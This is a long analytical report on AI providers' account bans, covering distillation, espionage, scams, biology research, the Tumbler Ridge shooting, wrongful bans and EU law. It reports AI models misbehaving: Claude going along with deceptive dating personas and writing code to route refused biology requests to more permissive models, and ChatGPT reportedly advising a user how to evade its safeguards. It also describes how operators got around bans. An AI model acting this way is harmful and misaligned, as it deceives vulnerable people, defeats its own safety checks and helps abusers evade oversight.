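A provider would probably have a stronger case over fake identities and stolen cards, because it could argue fraud without having to defend a clause that forbids customers to compete with it. That would help against the campaigns Anthropic described. But the provider would have to rely on the clause against a company that paid honestly, gave its real name and trained a competing model on the replies.

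### Action by the US government and Congress

In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share intelligence on distillation campaigns with American AI companies and to help them coordinate their defences. Lawfare found these steps underwhelming. Better intelligence could help providers find accounts used for distillation sooner, but it does not raise the penalty for a company that can replace banned accounts.

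The September warning by the NSA, CISA and FBI went further by naming companies and recommending countermeasures. In October, members of both parties proposed a bill to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

A more forceful bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies and create a public list of distillation attackers. Huxiu reported on 10 July that the House had passed it, but a Taiwanese news report of 29 July, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), said only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when a student opinion article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation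 in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), urged the government to pass it.

Critics object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so they could in effect widen the grounds for federal sanctions. According to 何, the critics would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists, and they want protection for open-source work and safety research.

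Those limits would fit the evidence well, because it is easier to verify that a company used thousands of fraudulent accounts and automated extraction than to verify why it read Claude's replies. Published evidence would also make it harder for an American company to use the list against a competitor.

Sanctions could stop distillation where bans have failed, because losing access to American chips or customers would hurt Alibaba far more than losing a few thousand accounts. Hansen also calls for adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. But the United States had already put SenseTime on that list in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, for other reasons, and according to Anthropic both later distilled Claude. A company already on the list has less to lose from being named again, so the threat should work better on companies not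 yet on it.

In Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, treated copying as something for engineers to solve. OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who score its models' replies, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of training data. Anthropic's October results support Brockman's view so far, although no determined laboratory has yet fully tested those defences.

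## Crime, espionage and violence: have bans stopped misuse?

Distillers need many exchanges with a model, but spies, thieves and scammers may get what they want before anyone notices them. In the cases providers have published, the ban often came after serious harm, and some banned users soon regained access by another route.

### Which cases become public

Most of the evidence comes from threat reports in which providers describe misuse they have stopped, and they choose which cases to include. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse".

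These reports can't show how often bans work. They leave out offenders the provider never noticed, and someone who gives up after one ban leaves nothing more to report. Providers also see little of what happens outside their services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam in Cambodia based mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their prompts suggested they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

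The effect of a ban also depends on how much the user relied on the model. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given hackers new abilities. The hackers mostly used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and fix code faster, so a ban slowed their work but did not prevent it. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations the company described. Hackers who rely on a model that heavily lose more when their account closes, at least until they connect another model.

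### Bans that came after the damage

The Russian-speaking spies whom Anthropic tentatively links to Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation but gives no date and doesn't say whether the spies returned.

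Cutting off Claude probably interrupted the group's work on malware, though it could not recover the stolen files or clean the victims' computers. The spies had set up AI agents to check whether security products recognized their malware and, if so, to keep rewriting it until they didn't. The group would need another capable model to continue that work.

Protecting the victims took measures other than account bans. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on one of the group's methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi. A public warning like this helps hotels and their guests no matter which AI model the spies use next.

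Criminals can move even faster. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into one software company and stole its data in bulk within hours. Anthropic's fastest reported bans on distillers came within two hours of the start of an attack, which might still have been too slow to stop this theft.

Anthropic's report includes operations that it caught at very different stages:

| Operation | Progress before the ban | What the ban could not undo |
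|---|---|---|
| Company building software to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Pilot stage, with no evidence of use on real targets | No known harm |
| French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles, with few real readers | Articles already online |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | A rocket test that apparently failed | A simulation toolkit that works without Claude |
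| Consultant to Mali's state intelligence service | A surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards | The system itself, which runs on local models |
| Hacker attacking European political groups | Access inside at least 14 organizations | Stolen records of party donors and members |

The profiling software is the best example of a timely ban. An AI provider can sometimes catch an operation while its members are still planning and building it, whereas a social network usually sees only the finished posts. In Mali, the consultant had used Claude to design and write software that his client could run without it, so the ban did not affect the surveillance.

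The Chinese dating studio had also done much of its harm by the time Anthropic acted. Its fake personas sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks that Anthropic examined. Some users told a persona about a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude replied in character. In a few exchanges, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but still went along with the deception.

The studio bought its access through resellers, so it could probably have bought more after the ban. Anthropic doesn't say whether the studio did so. Removing the apps from Apple's and Google's stores might have hurt the studio more than the ban did, because it would have had to win new customers, as the booters did after police seized their web addresses. The studio had also prepared for removal by disguising the links between more than 20 versions of its app.

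### Operators who came back

Some operations have returned to the same provider. OpenAI exposed a Russian influence campaign called Stop News in October 2024. A year later it reported that it had banned another set of accounts producing material for the same fake news outlets. This time the operators made far fewer images with ChatGPT and used it more for text, including scripts for videos they made with other companies' tools.

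The campaign still reached few people, though the bans may not be the reason. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most successful post had four retweets. OpenAI also lowered its estimate of the original campaign's reach after researchers found that its claimed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional.

According to OpenAI, large scam centres also very often try to restart after a disruption, with changes that make them harder to recognize. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. After banning the accounts, Anthropic expected the person to try again, so it built detection around the pattern of activity. This is sensible because a new email address doesn't change how someone works.

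### Biology research and regional bans

Anthropic's five biology cases involve dual-use research, which can help people develop medicines or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

In two of these cases, both involving venoms and toxins, Anthropic closed the accounts for breaking its regional rules. One of the researchers had told Claude to be vague about which substances were involved when writing progress reports for a national programme. That could suggest weapons work, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished results private. The regional breach was much easier to prove than the purpose of the work.

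By banning a scientist under the regional rule, the company avoids making an accusation it can't prove. But the rule doesn't affect someone doing the same research in a supported country, and the banned scientist may learn only to hide their location better. Anthropic concludes that the safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. A provider would then check the person and institution before giving access, instead of looking for a reason to remove them afterwards.

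Safeguards in the model can limit damage before an account is banned. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

Bans did much less against a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, some linked to military institutions. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated, banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays that hid where the requests came from. It also warned other AI companies and government authorities.

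The platform's operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, its customers kept reaching Claude through services with zero-retention contracts. The operator also began sending biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator described the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude gave editorial help with it.

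### Whom does a ban on a relay punish?

By the time Anthropic closed the relay that handled the orthopoxvirus grant application, the customer behind the application had already finished it. All of the relay's dozen or more customers lost that route to Claude, whatever they had used it for.

A ban is supposed to punish the person who broke the rules, but here the reseller held the account. The customer may never have learned that the grant application had attracted attention. That person could go to another reseller, where a provider that didn't know their name would have trouble recognizing them.

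Closing the relay was still reasonable, because it was reselling Claude without permission and hiding its customers. But this penalized the reseller. To hold the scientist responsible, Anthropic would have to find out who they were, perhaps with help from the reseller or a government. Even then, it might conclude that the research was legitimate.

### Moving to another model

The chikungunya platform is one of the clearest examples of displacement, because its operator built software to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Operators also appear to move between American providers. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI linked to the actor behind one OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Anthropic also found a political operation in Kenya using Claude, after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own service.

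When people run open-weight models themselves, there is no provider to receive a tip about misuse. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. According to OpenAI, the user's other activity mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

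The refusal did not stop the campaign, but the campaign achieved little. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had at most four views, and the user reported that social networks removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The campaign could easily replace a text generator, but it still needed social media accounts that people would read.

Anthropic also found people preparing to work without Claude while they still used it. One was a Chinese military researcher building software to plan attacks on radar and air defences. The researcher connected the software to a model on an internal network, which closing the researcher's Claude account would not disable.

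Other users prefer hosted American models even when alternatives are available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups, probably in China, that got around OpenAI's regional block and used ChatGPT to criticize American technology policy. OpenAI could not say why they hadn't used Chinese models. Quality, habit or convenience could explain it. Whatever the reason, a ban would deprive such users of a tool they prefer.

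These cases show that some banned users move to another provider or an open-weight model, but the reports don't say what share do. Providers could measure part of that share by agreeing on a sample of banned operations and checking how many reappeared on one another's services within six months. This would miss users who switched to running open-weight models on their own computers.

Displacement matters more for some tasks than others. Someone who wants scam messages translated may get nearly the same result from a weaker model, but switching may seriously hinder an attacker who relies on a model to run a long, complicated break-in. The delay may also give the victim time to respond.

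### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

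OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its software had flagged the account for possible violent intentions, and human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". It therefore did not tell the police.

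British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended calling the police and that the company's leaders, including Sam Altman, overruled them. This claim is based on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

The ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognizing people who return after a ban, but the company found her second account only after police had released her name. It then shared the account with them. O'Leary does not say when Van Rootselaar opened the second account or what she used it for, so it is unclear whether finding it sooner would have given OpenAI a better warning.

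OpenAI's conduct after the shooting also drew criticism. The province told SeekYourSounds that OpenAI staff met provincial officials the day after the attack, in a meeting that was already planned, but did not mention the account. The company asked for a police contact the following day.

### What changed afterwards

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa later that month. In her letter two days after the meeting, O'Leary said the company had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would consider a referral. Under the new rules, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

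She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and a periodic review of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked OpenAI to go further by reviewing every message it had flagged in the past year again and deciding whether it should go to the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

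In early September, witnesses to the shooting filed new lawsuits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). On 21 September the province sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. It wants money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

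The province says "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but a call in June would have come almost eight months before the shooting, and its effect would have depended on what the police could have found and done at the time.

Van Rootselaar's messages to ChatGPT are important evidence on that point, and OpenAI resisted releasing them. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general complained in September about the company's refusal. OpenAI has since lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

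The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its own safeguards when asking about violent scenarios. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quotes it as telling her, "You can still be twisted". If the report is accurate, OpenAI had to answer for ChatGPT's advice as well as for not alerting the police.

### Should a provider call the police?

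Banning a dangerous person from a service doesn't make them less dangerous, and it may make them harder to monitor. While the account is open, the provider can see whether the person's messages become more specific or more urgent. Once the provider closes the account, it loses that information, and if the person opens another account under a different name, they look like a new user. If the provider hasn't told the police, perhaps nobody who knows about the threat is still monitoring it.

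This is a strong argument for referring serious cases to the police at the same time as banning the user. The police can speak to the person's family, look for weapons and check earlier reports, none of which an AI company can do. A referral also remains useful if the person moves to an open-weight model or stops using AI altogether.

The law professor Michael Geist accepts that in hindsight a report to the police would have done more good than the ban. But in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that a low threshold for such reports would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and expose people to needless police investigations. He also thinks a duty to report would be hard to confine to chatbots, since technology companies carry or store almost everything people write, including private emails.

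OpenAI similarly said that false alarms can distress people when the police show up. A novelist may ask about a school shooting for a book. Someone with frightening thoughts may want to talk about them to avoid acting on them, and might stop if telling a chatbot could bring the police to their home.

As with distillation, even a low error rate produces many false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Its software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. That makes nine correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. If the company reported every flagged user to the police, more than 99.9% of the people reported would not be planning an attack.

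If human reviewers kept all nine correct flags and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 109 referrals would remain, and roughly one in twelve would be correct. Real reviewers would surely miss some attackers, but the example shows why false alarms are a much stronger objection to automatic reporting than to reporting after careful review. Human reviewers had already examined Van Rootselaar's account, and staff had considered it serious enough to discuss a referral.

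Geist proposes that companies publish their standards for escalating a case and report each year how many disclosures they make to the authorities. If the standards proved too strict, the government could set common ones. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urges ministers to act immediately and bring chatbots under a planned law on online harms. These proposals are compatible, because a law could require companies to publish their standards and also set a minimum for referrals.

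If OpenAI published how many people it bans each year for credible talk of violence, that would help decide how far to lower the threshold for reporting them to the police. The police could probably look at every case if there were a few hundred a year, but not if there were 100,000, and most of the people reported would then probably be harmless. The figure would also have made it easier to judge Solomon's request for a review of a whole year's flagged messages.

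### Watching an account instead of closing it

A provider could also leave a worrying account open and watch it. After ChatGPT refused to help with a campaign against Takaichi, the user came back to the same account, and OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. Investigators could then search for the hashtags named in the user's report. If OpenAI had closed the account at the first request, it would probably have missed this evidence. OpenAI doesn't say that it left the account open on purpose.

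Watching an account instead of closing it is much riskier when the user may be planning to kill someone. The provider would be keeping a potential attacker as a customer, and its model's answers might help or encourage them. Staff would also have to read the private messages of a person who may have done nothing wrong, perhaps for months. And the person could still do the real planning elsewhere.

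Keeping the account open therefore makes sense only for a short time, and only if the model refuses anything dangerous and someone is ready to call the police if the messages get worse. If no one is assigned to read the messages, the provider has a record of the threat but no better chance of stopping it. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff had already read enough to discuss a referral to the police. More months of messages might have changed their decision, but the lower threshold that the company adopted later would also have changed it.

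For the most serious cases, a better policy is to refer the person to the police, close the account and search hard for any new account they open. OpenAI has promised to prioritize the highest-risk offenders when it looks for returning users. This is more proportionate than demanding identity documents from everyone. It will miss people who return with a false name and a new phone number, but if the company has already referred them, the police at least know whom to look for.

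## Wrongful bans, appeals and the law

The systems that catch scammers and model distillers also catch people who have broken no rule. A hobbyist may lose only an evening to such a mistake, but a company that relies on Claude may have to stop work until someone at Anthropic reads its appeal.

### People and companies locked out

Tom's Hardware reported that the Argentine start-up Belo lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once. Belo described the notice as vague and could appeal only through a Google form. It regained access after about 15 hours.

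Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, lost his Anthropic account for "suspicious" activity and regained it within hours, after the case became widely known. An Anthropic engineer said that using OpenClaw had never been a reason for a ban, but that didn't explain what had looked suspicious. Most banned users can't count on publicity, and Anthropic currently warns on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than normal.

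One affected company reported that its administrators could no longer log in to its workspace, but its API keys kept working and it still received a renewal bill. Anthropic has not confirmed this report. If it is accurate, the administrators could neither see what the company was spending nor cancel the keys. That would be especially dangerous if a thief's use of a stolen key had triggered the suspension.

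In October 2026 many of the complaints came from Russians. According to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026), users in Russia began reporting bans on 1 October, and Anthropic referred in its letters to suspicious signals that pointed to a violation. The users included Roman Maresov, who runs e-commerce at the technology company Yandex, and a subscriber who had paid $200 a month for more than a year.

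Later that month, users said that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification showed a Russian* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans as Russian Users* (2026) reported that one of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that it closed the accounts because of the users' nationality.

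Banning a customer in Russia enforces a published rule, even if the customer has done no harm. The New Zealand case is harder to justify. Anthropic's regional rules cover where customers are and who owns their companies, so closing an account only because of the customer's passport would seem to go beyond them. But the subscriber may have used Claude on a visit to Russia, or shared a payment card with a banned user. Without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether the ban was a mistake.

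### The five parts of due process

Due process is the fair procedure people should get before an authority takes something important from them, or at least soon afterwards. Its main parts are notice, reasons, a chance to respond, an impartial reviewer, and a penalty that fits the offence. These are also sensible tests of how an AI company treats its customers, even though it is not a court.

OpenAI and Anthropic promise less notice and explanation than a banned user would want. OpenAI tells users on a help page that the notice of an account closure contains the reason and the next steps. But OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify you with details and reasons". Anthropic warns users whose prompts appear to break its usage policy, but its appeals page doesn't promise a warning before every ban or an explanation afterwards. On another help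 page, Anthropic does promise a warning before suspension, but that page deals with reports of illegal content.

Users can usually contest a ban only after they have lost access. At Anthropic, they log in to the closed account and fill in a form, and members of a suspended organization can click a button to request a review. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its notice and has a separate form for people who can't open the email. It asks users to explain why the closure was a mistake, which is hard to do well if they know only that their account showed suspicious signals.

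Waiting for an appeal decision can itself be a penalty. OpenAI aims to finish reviewing appeals within 10 business days, or longer for complex cases, according to *UK Online Safety Act*, its page for British users. A wrongly banned freelancer could lose two weeks of work even if OpenAI met that target.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers all its users an independent reviewer. Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the detection systems and handles the appeals. Different members of the team may do the two jobs, but they still have an interest in the systems appearing accurate. OpenAI reported to the EU that in 2024 a human reviewed each appeal, and that people had typically judged the violations that led to a termination. A second reviewer can catch a careless mistake but may be less willing to question a bad policy.

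When OpenAI chooses a penalty, it considers how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before, and it can suspend an account temporarily as a step between a warning and closure. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy as a ground for a ban, but opening an account from an unsupported country can apparently be enough on its own. A harmless customer in an unsupported country may therefore face a heavier penalty for a first offence than someone who submits a forbidden prompt for the first time.

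### 11.4 million bans and 42,000 reversals

In July, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. That was almost eight times the total that Anthropic had given in January for the previous six months. The table shows all the half-yearly figures since Anthropic published its first set in February 2025:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
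|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Appeals grew about as fast as bans in 2026, but successful appeals grew 25-fold. At the previous success rate, Anthropic would have overturned about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. Its systems may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more careful or more generous. A single faulty filter that wrongly banned 29,000 people could also explain the whole difference. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by reason, so they don't show which happened.

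The numbers caused an outcry in China in October. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, took the rejection of nine in ten appeals as evidence that the company would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one offender. But those rejections may have been correct. The article also assumed, without giving data, that most people who appealed were developers and other heavy users. Many may have been resellers trying to recover their stock of accounts.

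Dividing overturns by bans gives a much lower figure, 0.37%. This would be the rate of wrongful bans only if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and no one else won an appeal. But some wrongly banned users switch to ChatGPT instead of appealing, and reviewers reject some valid appeals.

A simple formula shows how much depends on these unknowns. If O is the number of wrongful bans that the provider overturns, a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and r is the share of their appeals that succeed, then

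wrongful bans = O / (a × r)

Anthropic's published figures are consistent with a wide range of wrongful ban rates, even assuming that all 42,000 overturned bans were wrongful. If half of the wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of them won, there were 105,000 wrongful bans, or about 1% of all bans. If only 5% appealed and half of those won, there were 1.68 million, or about 15%.

The ratio of appeals to bans is no better as a guide to how many bans were mistaken. A reseller may lose thousands of accounts and appeal none of the bans, which lowers the ratio without making any ban more accurate. Some bans may also be issued in one period and overturned in the next. A provider may restore an account as a second chance even when the ban was correct. Even in a quiet period such as the first half of 2025, when Anthropic overturned only 1,000 bans, the number of mistaken bans could have been many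 times higher.

Anthropic could estimate the rate of wrongful bans by reviewing a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed. If independent reviewers found 100 mistakes among 2,000 bans, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take one percentage point. Across 11.4 million bans, that would be roughly 570,000 mistakes. The reviewers could also be wrong, especially without hearing from the users, but their findings would still be far more informative than a count of appeals.

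### Figures from other companies

The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover government requests and child safety, not worldwide totals for bans or appeals. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, its separate spreadsheets for the EU include data on account restrictions and complaints, but OpenAI counts warnings as a type of suspension. Comparing its suspension figures directly with Anthropic's ban figures would be misleading.

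*Public Data. Public Sources*, a comparison of company disclosures by the campaign site No AI Lockout, also found no OpenAI table like Anthropic's. For Google, it found no figures on bans from its AI services, only general rules, such as a limit of two appeals in some cases when a user loses a Google account.

According to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, 42% of user appeals on the social network Tumblr succeeded in the second half of 2025. Those appeals covered individual posts as well as accounts, and a post may be easier to judge than an account's whole history. A high success rate could mean that moderators make many mistakes or that they correct them readily.

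TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. If that rate applied to all of those removals, about 220,000 were mistakes. A company's own accuracy rate needs outside checking, but it is at least an estimate of how often moderation decisions are wrong overall, which overturn rates don't provide.

### How a small error rate produces many wrongful bans

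Honest users greatly outnumber abusive ones, so even a low error rate can mean that a sizable share of bans are wrongful. Reports to the police have the same problem. Suppose a service has 100 million honest accounts and 1 million abusive ones. If its software bans 0.1% of the honest accounts and 90% of the abusive ones, it bans 100,000 honest accounts and 900,000 abusive ones, so one in ten banned accounts belongs to an honest user.

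The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Honest accounts banned | Abusive accounts banned | Share of bans that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| Only 100,000 abusive accounts exist | 100,000 | 90,000 | 53% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 10,000 | 900,000 | 1.1% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.01%, but detection falls to 80% | 10,000 | 800,000 | 1.2% |

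In the second row, the software is as accurate as before, but most of its bans are wrong because there are fewer offenders. A filter for a rare crime therefore needs much stronger evidence than one for common spam.

Under the more cautious policy in the last row, the provider bans 90,000 fewer honest users than in the original example but leaves 100,000 more abusive accounts open. That would be a good trade if those accounts were used to write spam, but a terrible one if they were used to help people build weapons.

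These rates apply to whole accounts over some period, such as a year, rather than to single requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent. A developer who sends 1,000 honest requests then has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. If one flag were enough for a ban, the service would soon ban most of its busiest honest customers.

### Contracts and constitutional rights

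A wrongly banned user's first legal claim is under the contract, which usually favours the company and may not even guarantee an appeal. OpenAI's usage policies, as quoted by ConductAtlas, told users that they "may have the ability to appeal". ConductAtlas notes that API customers may have no binding right to appeal unless their own contract includes it.

The US Constitution generally does not protect users from account bans, because its guarantees of due process and free speech restrict the government, and a private company that closes an account is not normally acting for the government. Those guarantees might apply if officials forced the company to ban someone. Otherwise, an American user has to rely on the contract or on ordinary laws, such as those against discrimination and deceptive business practices. ConductAtlas suggests that a provider could violate federal rules on unfair or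 deceptive practices if it enforced its policies inconsistently or without adequate notice.

There seems to be no well-known court ruling on whether an AI company wrongly banned a customer. This may be partly because a subscriber who pays $20 a month has little to gain from suing. A business may lose far more, but contracts such as Anthropic's exclude liability for lost profits and data.

European courts have been more willing to examine how technology companies close accounts. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down Facebook's terms on removing posts and suspending accounts. The court held that Facebook had to tell users about an intended suspension in advance, give the reason and let them respond. A chatbot company could argue that its private tool is different because the judges were weighing free expression on a social network, though users lose something valuable in both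 cases.

EU data protection law may also help, because it restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court applied this rule to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. The court found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A programmer who lost a livelihood to an automatic ban could make a similar argument, but the effect on someone who used Claude to plan holidays would probably not be serious enough.

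### How far the Digital Services Act reaches

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to giving banned users due process. It covers "intermediary services", which carry or store other people's information, and puts heavier duties on some kinds of service than on others. The following summary draws on the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), except for Article 23:

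| Article | Services covered | What it offers a banned user |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Clear rules, enforced diligently, objectively and proportionately |
| 17 | Services that host users' information | A specific statement of reasons |
| 20 | Online platforms | A free complaints system, open for at least six months, in which software alone may not decide |
| 21 | Online platforms | Access to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding |
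| 23 | Online platforms | A warning before suspension for frequently posting clearly illegal content |

A statement of reasons under Article 17 must include the facts the company relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. Anthropic's letters to Russian users, as reported, would fall well short of this. But the article applies only when a company acts because a user's information is illegal or against its terms. That plausibly covers a ban for a forbidden prompt, but may not cover one for living in an unsupported country or paying with a stolen card.

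Chatbots fit the law's categories poorly. ChatGPT and Claude store users' prompts, files and past conversations, which looks like hosting. But their main purpose is to write new text, which is not information that the user provided.

The case for calling a private chat an online platform is weaker still. A platform must spread information to the public, which the text published by the Council of the EU defines as a potentially unlimited number of third parties. Normally, only the user sees a private chat. The complaint and dispute rights in Articles 20 and 21 therefore probably do not cover private chats. They are more likely to cover public features, such as OpenAI's forum or its store of customized chatbots.

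Anthropic and OpenAI describe their coverage differently. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the act. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT's chat interface, search, store and forum, and OpenAI adds that users can challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20. A company that reports on a service does not necessarily accept that all of the act's duties apply to that service.

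A ban on a whole account complicates this distinction. If OpenAI closes an account over a private conversation, the user may also lose access to the forum and the store. The user could argue that Article 20 applies because they have lost a platform account too. OpenAI could reply that it imposed the ban because of a private conversation that had nothing to do with the platform. The act's wording doesn't clearly settle the matter.

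On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which puts it in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the extra duties apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September.

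ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) will give banned users only limited help. OpenAI will have to assess risks to fundamental rights and publish a short summary of its terms, including the ways to challenge a decision. But Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which the law treats separately from search engines. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) call ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and say it remains to be seen whether the EU will designate the chat function too. They think the chat function might still count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess.

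Companies that use a model through the API probably get the least protection from the act, because the provider runs a model for them and doesn't publish their information or store it the way a website host does. The businesses that could lose the most from a wrongful ban may therefore have to negotiate their own protection.

### Would explanations help evaders?

Providers have a serious reason to keep their explanations of bans short. If Anthropic told a reseller that the same payment card had appeared on 40 banned accounts, the reseller would use different cards next time. Appeals can also reveal information, since an offender could submit several excuses and see which one works.

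A provider can tell a banned user which rule it believes they broke without revealing how it detected the breach. An honest traveller who reads "We believe you opened this account from an unsupported country" knows what to dispute, while a reseller in that country learns almost nothing new. The provider could also give the dates and general type of the activity, such as attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and keep the technical traces secret.

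Secrecy also hurts honest users more than large-scale offenders. Someone with 5,000 accounts can work out what triggers a ban by changing the payment card on some and the network on others, then seeing which survive, but a freelancer with one account can't. Vague notices slow the offender down, which may be useful, but they can leave the freelancer with no idea how to respond.

The DSA leaves room for a provider to withhold a detection method and still explain what it thinks the user did. Article 17 requires reasons that are as precise as "reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and it exempts deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. In a few cases even a basic explanation would reveal too much, for instance if a notice would alert a suspect to a police investigation.

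### Fairer ways to close an account

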